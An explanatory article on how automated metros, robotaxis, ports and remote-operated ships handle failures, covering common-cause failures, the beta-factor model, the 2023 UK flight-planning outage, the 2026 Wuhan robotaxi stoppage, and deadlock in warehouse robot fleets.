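# Human oversight and failure in highly automated logistics and transport

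## Automated transport and the people who remain

An automated transport system carries people or goods without a driver at the controls. Examples include driverless metros, robotaxis, self-driving trucks, delivery drones, carrier vehicles in container ports, warehouse robots and a few cargo ships. Driverless metros date back to 1981, while robotaxis became a mass service only in the 2020s. All these systems still depend on the daily work of people, including controllers, engineers, remote operators and station staff. There are fewer workers per vehicle than there once were, and many work far from the vehicles. They matter most when a part breaks or a vehicle meets a situation its software cannot resolve.

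These systems have much the same parts. The vehicles have motors, brakes, sensors and computers. Central software, called the coordinator, assigns routes, tasks or permission to move to many vehicles. The infrastructure consists of signals, maps, positioning equipment and radio links. There is also a control room, which the road and shipping industries usually call a remote operations centre. In an ordinary movement, the coordinator gives a vehicle a destination or a stretch of track, the vehicle works out its position and sets off, and it reports back by radio to the coordinator and the control room's screens.

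Sectors differ in where they make decisions. A metro train needs new permission from the signalling system for every stretch of line, while a robotaxi makes its driving decisions on board and needs the coordinator mainly to find its next passenger.

### Four examples

Most new driverless metros use communications-based train control. Each train reports its position by radio, and computers on the ground send back how far it may go. The track is closed to other traffic, and on many lines platform screen doors keep passengers off it. Paris Line 14 runs without drivers, but people still work on it in other jobs. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by a company that operates such lines, describes work moving towards maintenance, system integration and supervision from control centres, with staff still in the stations to help passengers.

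*Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), published by UITP, the international association of public transport, counted 2,279 km of fully automated metro in 60 cities at the end of 2023. That was 11% of the world's metro length and 75% more than in 2020. Riyadh has since opened six automated lines, which Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros (as of 2025)* lists as 176 km long with 85 stations. Those lines alone raise the total to 2,455 km, so the "2,300 km" that RATP Dev cites from a February 2024 analysis is too low for 2026.

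Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, equips its cars with their own sensors and computers, but others own the roads, traffic lights and mobile network they use. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and a planned 20,000 by the end of 2027. A month earlier, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities with service. The best figures on the people who support the cars are from February. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives 3,000 vehicles, more than 400,000 rides a week and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any moment.

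At Tuas, on Singapore's western coast, driverless vehicles carry containers between the quay and the storage yard, where automated cranes stack them. The port has 14 working berths and has handled 25 million twenty-foot container units since September 2022, according to PSA Singapore's *Tuas Port Marks 25 Million TEUs* (2026). In 2025, when the port had 11 berths, Automotive Logistics' *PSA is using the latest automation technology to increase container throughput* reported more than 300 driverless vehicles there, coordinated by a fleet management system. These vehicles use embedded radio tags to follow fixed tracks. Singapore's Ministry of Transport, in *Automated & autonomous vehicles*, describes a coming generation that will navigate by sensors and work in the same areas as crewed vehicles.

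PSA calls Tuas the world's largest fully automated container terminal, but people still do some of the work there. According to the trade magazine Southeast Asia Infrastructure, crane operators still load and unload the ships, though from control centres instead of cabs above the quay. Workers are also needed to fasten and unfasten the containers on board, a difficulty that PSA acknowledges in Maritime Gateway's *PSA's vision for a smarter and more resilient port ecosystem*. Staff also talk to each other often by radio. Maritime Professional's *PSA Singapore Chooses Motorola Solutions' TETRA Radio Technology During Port Expansion* (2026) gives the supplier's figures of more than 4,000 radio users and 540,000 voice calls a day, although these cover PSA's operations across Singapore, not just Tuas.

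Cargo shipping has moved least towards automation. The company Massterly runs a remote operations centre at Horten in Norway for three electric ships: the container vessel *Yara Birkeland*, and *Marit* and *Therese*, which carry a food wholesaler's goods across the Oslofjord. According to Kongsberg, the technology company behind the systems, staff there monitor the ships, send out engineers to fix faults and can take over by remote control if necessary. Regulators let the centre add ships one by one. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* dates the approval for one ship to July 2025 and for two ships per operator to October, with a trial of three beginning in February 2026.

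SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute and a partner in the work, reports in *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* that by June 2026 a single chief engineer ashore was overseeing all three ships. The navigators and captains remain on board, and *Marit*, built to cross the fjord without people, carries two while it awaits final approval. Reiner (2026) judges in *Autonomy Offshore* that large crewless cargo ships on the open ocean remain a longer-term prospect, whereas small uncrewed craft already survey seabeds and inspect pipelines. The United Nations' International Maritime Organization adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May (IMO, 2026), and the code is voluntary for at least two years.

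### Faults, failures and safe states

Engineers distinguish between a broken part and a lost function, and they have separate terms for the ways a design can cope with each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | An abnormal condition in a part, which may or may not lead to a failure | Dirt covers one of a robotaxi's cameras. |
| Failure | The loss of the ability to do a required function | A metro train can no longer open its doors. |
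| Redundancy | A second means of doing the same job, ready if the first stops working | A ship has both a mobile-network link and a satellite link to shore. |
| Fail-safe | A design in which a failure leads to a harmless state, usually a stop | Springs clamp a train's brakes on when the air pressure holding them off drops. |
| Fail-operational | A design that keeps working after a failure, for long enough to reach safety | A drone with eight motors loses one and still flies to a landing place. |
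| Operational design domain | The conditions in which an automated system can work as designed | A robotaxi service covers mapped city streets in rain but not in snow. |
| Safe state | The condition a system enters when it cannot continue | A robotaxi pulls over and stops with its hazard lights on. |

If other cameras cover the dirty camera's view, the car has a fault but not a failure, and it can finish its trip. If they do not, the car may be unable to detect a pedestrian on that side, which is a failure, and it should stop.

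Whether stopping is safe enough depends on where the vehicle is. A train that stops on a closed line is usually out of danger because the signalling holds back the next train, so railways have relied on fail-safe design. A drone cannot stop in mid-air with its motors off, and a ship without power drifts, so both need some fail-operational capacity, meaning the ability to keep working after a fault, to reach a safe state. Road engineers call this state a minimal risk condition, and the shipping industry calls it a fallback state.

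A system can also reach the edge of its operational design domain while all its parts are working. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes an agreement under which four companies will study how the crew of a very large ore carrier could leave the bridge empty, but only in set low-risk conditions such as open-ocean passage. Someone would have to be back on the bridge when the ship neared a busy strait.

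The same holds on the road, where automated systems cannot yet manage every situation that a human driver can. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) treats remote staff chiefly as a way to get a vehicle past such limits. A control room therefore has to deal with both broken equipment and working equipment in situations it cannot manage, and the two can look alike from a distance.

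### Level 4 on roads, Grade 4 on railways

Roads and railways each have an automation scale on which 4 means running without a driver, but the two scales measure different things.

The road scale comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering society SAE International, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. It grades how much of the driving task a system performs on a sustained basis, including steering, accelerating, braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, and planning manoeuvres. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while a human driver watches the road. At Level 3, it does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system does all the driving within its operational design domain and brings the vehicle to a safe state when something fails or the domain ends, so nobody has to stand ready to take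 over. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4.

J3016 defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant person gives to a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. With remote assistance, the vehicle still does the driving, so a Level 4 car that receives no answer to a request for help should be stuck, possibly in an awkward place, but not out of control. Because the level describes what the designers intended and doesn't measure how well the car performs, evidence from real fleets is needed to show whether their cars behave this way.

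Railways classify automation by Grades of Automation (GoA). At GoA1 a driver operates the train, and equipment guards against excess speed and missed signals. At GoA2 the train runs itself between stations, while a driver in the cab handles the doors and departures. GoA3 trains have an attendant on board but no driver. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* describes GoA4 as unattended operation. Equipment or the control centre then handles the doors, departures and first response to an emergency. Operators may still put staff on the trains or platforms, and some do so to reassure passengers on a new line.

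GoA4 applies to a whole railway, including the train, track, signalling and control room, so a train moved to an ordinary line would no longer qualify. SAE Level 4 applies to a vehicle's driving system, which has to cope with cyclists, roadworks and other people's mistakes on public streets. UITP counts a line as a metro only if it has an exclusive right-of-way, so metro trains avoid most of these hazards. Four decades of driverless metros therefore provide good evidence about automation on closed tracks but little about automation on city streets.

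Shipping's vocabulary is looser. IMO uses the term "maritime autonomous surface ship" for anything from a crewed vessel with automated functions to one that makes its own decisions with nobody aboard, so a reader cannot tell from the phrase "autonomous ship" whether anyone is on the bridge.

### Three arrangements of oversight

A level or grade of automation describes how much of the work the machine does, but not what the remaining people do. Operators organize their work in three main ways.

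In one arrangement, the machine proposes each action and does not move until a person approves it. This is the most cautious arrangement and the slowest. None of the four systems above uses it for ordinary movement, because a car in traffic cannot wait for approval of every lane change. It is still used at particular moments. Shi and colleagues list authorising one or more manoeuvres suggested by the vehicle among the tasks of remote assistance on roads, and they describe a related intervention in which an operator releases a stationary vehicle to start or resume its trip. The quay cranes at Tuas involve people even more closely, because the operator controls the lift.

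In another group, a person watches and may step in. Metro control centres and the Horten centre work this way. *A New Chapter*, from Singapore's port authority (MPA), describes a control centre at Tuas for managing the yard cranes and driverless vehicles remotely, which puts the port largely in the same group. Operators of small uncrewed vessels also work this way. Haagensen (2026), an executive at the marine survey company Ocean Infinity, describes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* how staff ashore monitor several vessels at once and intervene when required. A person watching may notice something the machine has missed, but only while paying attention and with the right picture on the screen.

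Robotaxis use the remaining arrangement, in which the system calls a person only when it needs one. Waymo states that its remote assistance agents do not continuously monitor a car or a group of cars. They respond to requests from the car's software, which can use or reject their advice. These requests are still frequent. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from the state regulator's data, 161,824 remote assistance stops in California between July and September 2026. That is about 4 for every 100 rides, roughly 1,760 a day, or one for every 206 miles driven. The count does not separate dangerous stops from minor ones, such as confusion over a badly parked van.

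This arrangement lets a fleet grow without a person watching every car, so it suits a company that wants 20,000 of them. Its weak point is that the software has to trigger the request for help. If the software misjudges a scene with high confidence, it sends no request, and the agent learns of the trouble late, perhaps from a passenger or a police officer.

The boundaries between the arrangements are not fixed. SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime are developing a shore control system that moves a crew from watching one ship closely toward being on call for several. To make this possible, the system shows operators only the most critical information while all is well. When a ship runs into difficulty, an alert sounds and the screens switch to the full view.

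When each person oversees more vehicles, they can know less about any one of them at the moment it fails, and the vehicle has to manage more on its own before help arrives. This section covers what the vehicle must handle alone and what a few remote people can still do.

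## How one shared fault stops a whole network

A few people can look after a large fleet only while its vehicles get into trouble at different times. Waymo's small team of remote assistance agents can serve thousands of cars because few of the cars need help at once. Similarly, a backup computer is useful only if it still works when the main one stops. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several parts that engineers installed to back each other up.

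### Why backups fail together

In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why a part failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why other parts failed with it. Suppose two pressure sensors share one connection to a pipe. If solids clog the connection, both sensors miss a dangerous rise in pressure, and so would a third sensor on the same connection. The clogging is the root cause, and the shared connection is the coupling factor.

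Engineers find coupling factors by looking for what the units share, and the units in automated transport systems share a lot. Two onboard computers may draw power from one supply. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, and even two different programs can fail together if both use the same faulty map. A whole fleet may rely on one cloud service, software that runs in a distant data centre. An update can put a new fault into every vehicle on the same night.

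Parts that share a fault can fail at different times. In Rausand's example, gas detectors in a room that has become too humid may fail a long time apart. The danger is that a second detector fails before anyone has found and repaired the first, so the time between inspections matters.

### The beta-factor model

The most common way to put a number on this risk is the beta-factor model. It divides the failure rate of one unit, λ, into two parts. A share β of the failures comes from causes that strike all the redundant units at once, and the rest are independent:

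λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

In a simple example, a system has two channels, either of which can do the job alone. Each channel fails on average once in 100,000 hours, so its failure rate λ is 0.00001 per hour. Engineers inspect both channels every 10 hours and repair whatever has failed, so the system fails only if both channels fail within the same 10-hour interval.

The chance that a given channel fails in an interval is about 0.00001 × 10 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If all failures were independent, the chance of both channels failing in the same interval would be 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100 million.

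Now let β be 5%. A shared cause strikes both channels in an interval with a probability of 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million. That is 500 times as likely as the independent double failure. (The independent part also shrinks slightly, because only 95% of failures now belong to it, but this hardly changes the total.)

If τ is the time between inspections, the ratio of shared to independent double failures is βλτ / (λτ)², which simplifies to β / λτ. More reliable channels and more frequent inspections therefore reduce both kinds of failure, but reduce the independent kind much faster. Adding a third identical channel would cut the independent risk to 1 in a trillion but leave the shared risk at 5 in a million.

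The result depends heavily on β, which is hard to measure because common-cause failures are rare. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, includes a checklist for estimating β, with about 40 questions on topics such as physical separation and maintenance. According to Rausand, the checklist gives values of 0.5% to 5% for the computers that make decisions and 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

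Field data suggest higher values. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed values of 11% to 20% for different types of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in their industry's 2013 handbook. The table applies some of these values to the two channels above.

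| β | Where the value comes from | Shared failure per 10-hour interval | Compared with independent double failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | IEC 61508, lowest for decision-making computers | 0.5 in a million | 50 times as likely |
| 5% | IEC 61508, highest for decision-making computers | 5 in a million | 500 times |
| 12% | Hauge and colleagues, shutdown valves | 12 in a million | 1,200 times |
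| 20% | Hauge and colleagues, fire dampers | 20 in a million | 2,000 times |

Valves and dampers on an oil platform are a poor guide to the exact figure for a robotaxi or a metro. Results also varied widely between the six installations, some of which had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment. But designers of automated transport probably also tend to assume that their equipment fails more independently than it does.

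The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every unit, never only some of them. Rausand also criticizes analysts for usually holding λ constant, because lowering β to reflect a better design then raises the calculated rate of independent failures, even though nothing has made those failures more likely.

Software fits the model worst. Bearings wear out at different times, but identical programs that receive the same input normally produce the same result, so an input that triggers a mistake in one copy also triggers it in the other. For that kind of fault, β is effectively 100% and the second copy adds no protection.

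### UK flight planning, 28 August 2023

A fault of this kind stopped the automatic processing of flight plans in the UK on a busy public holiday. The aircraft had pilots and the controllers were human, but all of them depended on one central system, much as a driverless fleet depends on its coordinator. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed an independent panel to investigate. Its findings are in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). NATS is the company that runs UK air traffic control, and its system extracts the UK part of each route for the controllers. The failure unfolded as follows:

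1. An airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans across Europe, added extra waypoints (named positions along the route) and sent the plan to NATS.
2. The NATS software found where the flight would enter UK airspace and searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because neither was in the plan that the airline had filed.
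3. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The airline's plan did contain DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted the match.
4. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software raised a critical error, and the main system disconnected itself to keep corrupt data away from controllers.
5. The backup took over, received the same plan, reached the same result and disconnected itself too.

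All this took about 20 seconds. The designers had given the two systems separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but both had the same hardware and software. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly meant to cover hardware failures and broken connections to other systems.

Staff then had to enter flight data by hand. They had seven terminals, enough for the few plans that the software normally rejected. Manual entry could handle about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. The controllers' system also held four hours of processed data, but this became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or route. Staff therefore updated flights already in the air first, and new departures waited.

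Two and a half hours after the failure, a limit of 360 flights an hour came into force across UK airspace. Within another two hours, the limit had fallen to 30. The faulty plan stayed at the head of the queue and stopped the system each time engineers reconnected it, until the manufacturer identified the problem. Automatic processing resumed almost six hours after the failure, and the last restrictions ended after nine and a half hours.

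More than 700,000 passengers faced delays or cancellations. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled and 95,000 waited more than three hours. The CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review* (2025), a progress report, counts more than 1,600 cancelled flights. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. NATS recorded no safety incidents as a direct result of the shutdown, which was therefore fail-safe in the strict sense, since it protected aircraft by reducing the whole network's capacity.

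The fault had been latent for years. NATS's design document had specified that the software must cope with duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer's programmers found the coding harder than expected and left the logic out. In June 2024, NATS discovered that the original 2018 version had contained a separate check, which would have sent the nonsensical plan to staff and carried on with the others. The manufacturer rewrote much of the program in 2021 for a change in airspace, and the new version, which ran on both systems, lacked the check.

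### Apollo Go in Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go is the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of its cars in Wuhan stalled in the road. The police received their first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some cars stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road without traffic lights, while other vehicles passed on both sides.

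About 100 cars stopped, though reports differ on the exact number. AP (2026) cites a police statement for "more than 100", while Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer in a video for "at least 100". Baidu had hundreds of robotaxis in the city, so the stoppage may not have affected the whole fleet.

Passengers had mixed success in getting help. The doors could be opened from inside, and one passenger got out when staff did not arrive within the five minutes promised on screen. Others were afraid of the traffic and called the police. In Wang (2026), *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, a passenger on the Third Ring Road says a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. Another passenger's SOS calls were cut off repeatedly,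 and customer service answered only after more than 20 attempts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The police reported no injuries, although Wang mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars.

Officials have confirmed very little about the cause. The police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised the authorities would publish their conclusions. Apollo Go had not disclosed the cause or its corrective measures by 5 September, when 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) described the service's partial return.

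凤凰网科技's July commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were as a result. An automated message in one car gave the cause as a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link to the central system was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought either the cloud link or a weakness in the algorithms could have triggered the stops.

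A lost link is the most likely of these explanations, but there is little evidence for it. A hundred cars are unlikely to have stopped on the same evening for unrelated reasons, so the timing is strong evidence of a shared cause. A fault in the cars' common software or bad data sent to all of them could also have produced the same pattern, though.

The regulatory response is similarly hard to establish. Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended its Wuhan service. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles nationwide and had told local governments to strengthen safety reviews. An account in The Edge Singapore relies on unnamed people, and the ministries concerned did not reply to its requests for comment. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de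 nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that the authorisations were back in force by late July. Passengers could call Apollo Go cars again in three Wuhan districts by early August.

In both Wuhan and the UK, the human fallback had too little capacity for a failure that affected everyone. NATS's terminals were meant for occasional rejected flight plans. Apollo Go's helpline and roadside staff also seem to have been able to deal with one stranded car but not a hundred. Waymo had a related problem in December 2025, when a blackout in San Francisco stopped many of its cars.

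### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to keep a damaging input away from the backup. The panel concluded that NATS's system should have been able to set the faulty plan aside and continue. NATS objected that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were affected, so stopping was safer. The manufacturer pointed out that later messages amend earlier ones, so losing one plan could corrupt later ones. Even so, it agreed in hindsight that the design should have kept data that had already stopped the main system from reaching the backup. This seems the most worthwhile of the possible changes because it needs no second program, though it would not help if a cloud service were lost.

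NATS calculated that replacing 80% of the automatic capacity by hand in the seven busiest months would require about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year. Given the cost of the 2023 failure, the extra staff would pay for themselves only if they prevented a similar event every seven to nine years. NATS also expected more typing errors, and the panel accepted that the expense was not justified.

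Diverse designs weaken the coupling factor. When two teams write different programs for the same job, a mistake in one is less likely to appear in the other. NATS uses diverse software for its most safety-critical systems, including radar and radio communication with aircraft. It told the panel that the main obstacle elsewhere was the cost of developing, integrating and checking the software. Neither NATS nor its supplier knew of any air traffic organisation that used diverse programs for flight plans.

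The panel recommended that NATS review its policy on diversity and explain which systems have it. The CAA's *Addendum* (2026) lists this recommendation among the 34 that are complete or part of continuing practice. The recommendation did not require NATS to install a second flight-planning program.

Critics of software diversity object that it adds complexity and new errors. Two programs need twice the maintenance, and every rule change has to be made correctly in both. Two teams may also make mistakes in the same difficult part of a task, or follow the same mistaken specification. When the programs disagree, something has to choose between them, and it can fail too.

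The beta-factor example shows roughly how reliable this deciding part must be. If diversity cuts β from 5% to 1%, the chance of a shared failure falls by 4 in a million per 10-hour interval. If the deciding part can disable both channels, and does so once in 2.5 million hours, it cancels that gain. For diversity to reduce the risk, the part must therefore be more than 25 times as reliable as either channel. This favours diversity where the deciding part can be very simple, or where a shared failure could kill people.

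Keeping the backup one version behind is a cheaper form of diversity. If NATS had still had the 2018 program on its backup, automatic processing would probably have kept running in August 2023. But the company changed the program in 2021 to suit a new airspace layout, and the old version might have mishandled flights through the new layout.

Staged release limits the damage from a bad update. The operator installs new software on a few vehicles, monitors them for a time, and updates the rest only if those vehicles run normally. During the rollout, engineers must support two versions and keep them compatible, and urgent security fixes take longer to reach the whole fleet. Changes to a central service are harder to stage because the operator first needs separate copies of the service for different districts.

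Releasing a change in stages works best against faults that appear quickly. NATS's system had processed more than 15 million flight plans before it received one with the combination of waypoints that made it fail. If a fault appears once in 15 million plans, a trial on 100,000 has less than a 1% chance of finding it.

Vehicles that can act safely on their own are less dependent on a control centre. China has drafted a mandatory national standard that would require an automated car to control itself sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The draft was ready for approval in June 2026, according to a July commentary by 凤凰网科技. A car that met this requirement could leave a ring road or find a safer place to stop without its link. It would need enough sensors, computing power and stored maps on board, which would add to its price. The cars would still share the same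 onboard software, so a mistake in how that software handles a lost link could affect all of them at once.

This remedy is more limited in metros. Without fresh permission from the signalling system, a train has no confirmation that the line ahead is clear. Local autonomy can bring the train to a safe stop, but moving it again requires either a second signalling system or staff who can authorise the movement.

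## How warehouse robots and port vehicles block one another

A fleet can also stop moving while every part is working. Hundreds of vehicles may share the narrow lanes of a warehouse or container yard, and a few that wait for each other can hold up the rest. Robotaxis sometimes block one another on public streets too, but engineers can analyse the problem precisely in warehouses and ports because a coordinator plans the traffic there.

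### Planning and reserving paths

The coordinator has to find a path for every vehicle from its start to its goal so that no two vehicles collide, a task called multi-agent path finding. The usual model divides the floor into cells and time into steps. In each step, a vehicle either waits or moves to a neighbouring cell. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019), which sets out the field's standard definitions, lists several ways two plans can conflict. In a vertex conflict, two vehicles occupy the same cell at the same step. In a swapping conflict, two neighbouring vehicles exchange cells in the same step and would meet head-on.

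Coordinators commonly avoid conflicts with a reservation table. The coordinator plans one vehicle at a time and records which cell it will occupy at each step, and later vehicles must plan around those entries. If robot 1 has reserved a cell for step 6, robot 2 must wait or take another route. Vehicles planned early get the shortest paths, and the last may find no path. On fixed lanes, coordinators often reserve longer zones for one vehicle at a time, much as railway signals do.

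Warehouse robots receive a new goal as soon as they reach the last one, so the planning never finishes. In *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated fleets of robots that accelerate, turn and run late as real ones do. They gave each planning program at most 20 seconds to find paths. When a program runs out of time, the coordinator can either apply a quick rule that moves each robot one step nearer its goal, or take the unfinished paths and add waits until nothing collides. Neither fallback was best in every setting. Adding waits worked better for large fleets on a floor with scattered obstacles, but it caused congestion in rooms joined by narrow doorways.

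### Deadlock and livelock

In a deadlock, each vehicle in a group waits for another member of the group, so none of them can move. In a livelock, the vehicles keep moving but get no closer to finishing their tasks.

Four vehicles are enough for a deadlock. Suppose two roads cross, each with one lane in each direction, and traffic keeps to the right. The crossing consists of four cells, and a vehicle going straight ahead needs two of them. If one vehicle enters from each direction at the same moment, each occupies its first cell and waits for a second cell that another vehicle occupies.

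| Vehicle | Heading | Cell it holds | Cell it needs next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | A (south-east) | B |
| 2 | West | B (north-east) | C |
| 3 | South | C (north-west) | D |
| 4 | East | D (south-west) | A |

Every vehicle followed the rules by entering a free cell, but now none can leave. A wait-for graph shows the problem, with a dot for each vehicle and an arrow from each vehicle to the one it is waiting for. Here the arrows run from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, from 3 to 4 and from 4 back to 1.

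This loop, or cycle, causes the deadlock because every vehicle in it is waiting for another. Without a cycle, the arrows would lead to a vehicle that is not waiting, which could move and free those behind it in turn. *The combinatorics of resource sharing* gives the general rule that, if every vehicle needs everything it is waiting for, there is a deadlock if and only if the graph contains a cycle. The rule changes when vehicles have alternatives. If vehicle 3 could turn right out of the crossing instead of going straight on, it would free cell C and the others could follow.

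Software can search for cycles of vehicles waiting for one another. *A traffic management system for large and heterogeneous vehicles* (2026) describes a coordinator for narrow industrial sites that builds a graph of which vehicle must go before which. The coordinator follows each branch as far as possible, and if it returns to a vehicle already on that branch, it has found a deadlock. It also looks for jams in which the waits form a chain without a loop. The vehicle at the head of the chain must be stuck for some other reason, such as a breakdown.

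Backing out one vehicle breaks the cycle. If vehicle 4 reverses out of D, vehicle 3 can cross D and leave, then vehicle 2 can cross C and vehicle 1 can cross B. Vehicle 4 then has a clear path. This works only if the lane behind vehicle 4 is empty, which is least likely when traffic is heavy.

Reserving cells in a fixed order prevents the deadlock. Suppose every vehicle must reserve both its cells before it enters, requesting them in alphabetical order. Vehicle 4 needs D and A, so it must request A first. While vehicle 1 holds A, vehicle 4 waits outside without holding anything, and D stays free for vehicle 3. No cycle is possible, because a vehicle that holds one cell can wait only for a cell with a later letter, and the letters cannot keep rising all the way round a loop. This method wastes some space, since A stands empty while vehicle 4 is still crossing D.

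In theory, all four vehicles could also move forward at the same instant. Some planning programs allow this, but real vehicles rarely start at exactly the same time, and one that starts late could be hit in the side.

In a livelock, vehicles keep moving but make no progress. A wait-for graph does not reveal this, because the vehicles are not waiting. For example, two robots that meet in an aisle may both step aside to the left, then both to the right, and keep blocking each other. The coordinator therefore has to measure progress, for example by the time since each robot last completed a task. Replanning can itself cause a livelock. *OpenRing* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a vehicle may drive forever without reaching its exit if the planner can change its route without limit. The system in the paper allows each vehicle ten route changes.

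### Late vehicles and stale plans

A collision-free plan works like a timetable, and it becomes outdated when a vehicle falls behind. Suppose robot 1 is due to cross a cell at step 10 and robot 2 at step 12. If robot 1 waits two steps for a person to walk past, both robots reach the cell at the same time. If robot 1 breaks down in the cell, it blocks every later path through that cell.

When a vehicle breaks down, the simplest response, which *Introducing Delays in Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2023) calls trivial, is to halt all the others until someone fixes it. This is safe but stops all traffic on the floor. The coordinator can instead try to adapt the old plan, but *When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding* (2025) cites early research showing that this can be harder than computing a new one.

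The robots also keep moving while the planner works on a new plan, so the planner has to start from a forecast of where they will be when it finishes. Yan and colleagues found that these forecasts never matched the robots' real progress exactly, and that very frequent replanning could make the errors accumulate. In simulations of up to 2,000 robots, small fleets did best with frequent plans that covered a short period, while large fleets did better with less frequent plans that covered a longer one.

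One of the two main defences against delay is a k-robust plan, which stays free of collisions as long as no vehicle is more than k steps late. The planner achieves this by keeping each cell empty for k steps after a vehicle is due to leave it. With k = 2, robot 2 in the example could not enter the cell before step 13.

These gaps reduce capacity because a cell can serve at most one vehicle every k + 1 steps. With k = 2, the maximum flow through a busy cell falls to a third. A large k can also leave a robot with no available path. In *Robust Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery with Delays* (2023), such a robot tries again at the next step, when the others have moved. A robot that is more than k steps late still needs a new plan.

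The other defence keeps the planned order in which vehicles pass through each cell but ignores the planned times. Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses* for robots that slow down unexpectedly. Robot 2 may enter the cell once robot 1 has left, whether that happens at step 11 or step 500. As long as the robots follow this rule, delays cannot cause a collision.

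However, the planned order must not contain a cycle, or the robots will wait for each other forever. *CREST* (2026), a study of robots that rearrange warehouse shelves, shows that a plan that tolerates a delay of one step never produces such a cycle. A small k and a fixed order therefore work well together. But if a robot breaks down, every robot due to use its remaining cells after it has to wait, and so do the robots behind them.

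### Throughput and deadlocks in simulated fleets

Lin and colleagues measured how these rules affect throughput and deadlocks on simulated floors with one-way aisles. The table shows their results for floors with 9 and 16 crossings. The throughput figures are for undisturbed traffic, while the deadlock counts include runs in which vehicles stopped unexpectedly or the coordinator received information late.

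| Method | Vehicles leaving per minute | Runs that deadlocked |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 1 | 36 of 36 |
| Strict planned order | 16–18 | None |
| Planned order with some switching | 26 | 13 of 36 |
| New plan every two seconds | 46 | 6 of 48 |
| OpenRing | 49 | 0 of 48 |
| OpenRing without a planner | 43 | 0 of 48 |

Keeping strictly to the planned order prevented deadlocks but delivered only about a third as many vehicles as the best methods, because the other vehicles waited for each late one. Replanning every two seconds was much faster but less dependable. In one run, delays led a vehicle to take the last free place on a ring of aisles, and all 36 vehicles stopped permanently. This was a larger version of the four-vehicle deadlock. Each stretch of aisle held two vehicles, so eight vehicles in the wrong places were enough to close a ring around one block.

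A fleet can also deadlock when there is plenty of room. In another run, vehicles had to go through each crossing in the planned order, so they waited there for any that were late. After about four minutes, all 72 vehicles were standing still, although the aisles ahead of them had space. A check that only counted free spaces would have missed this deadlock.

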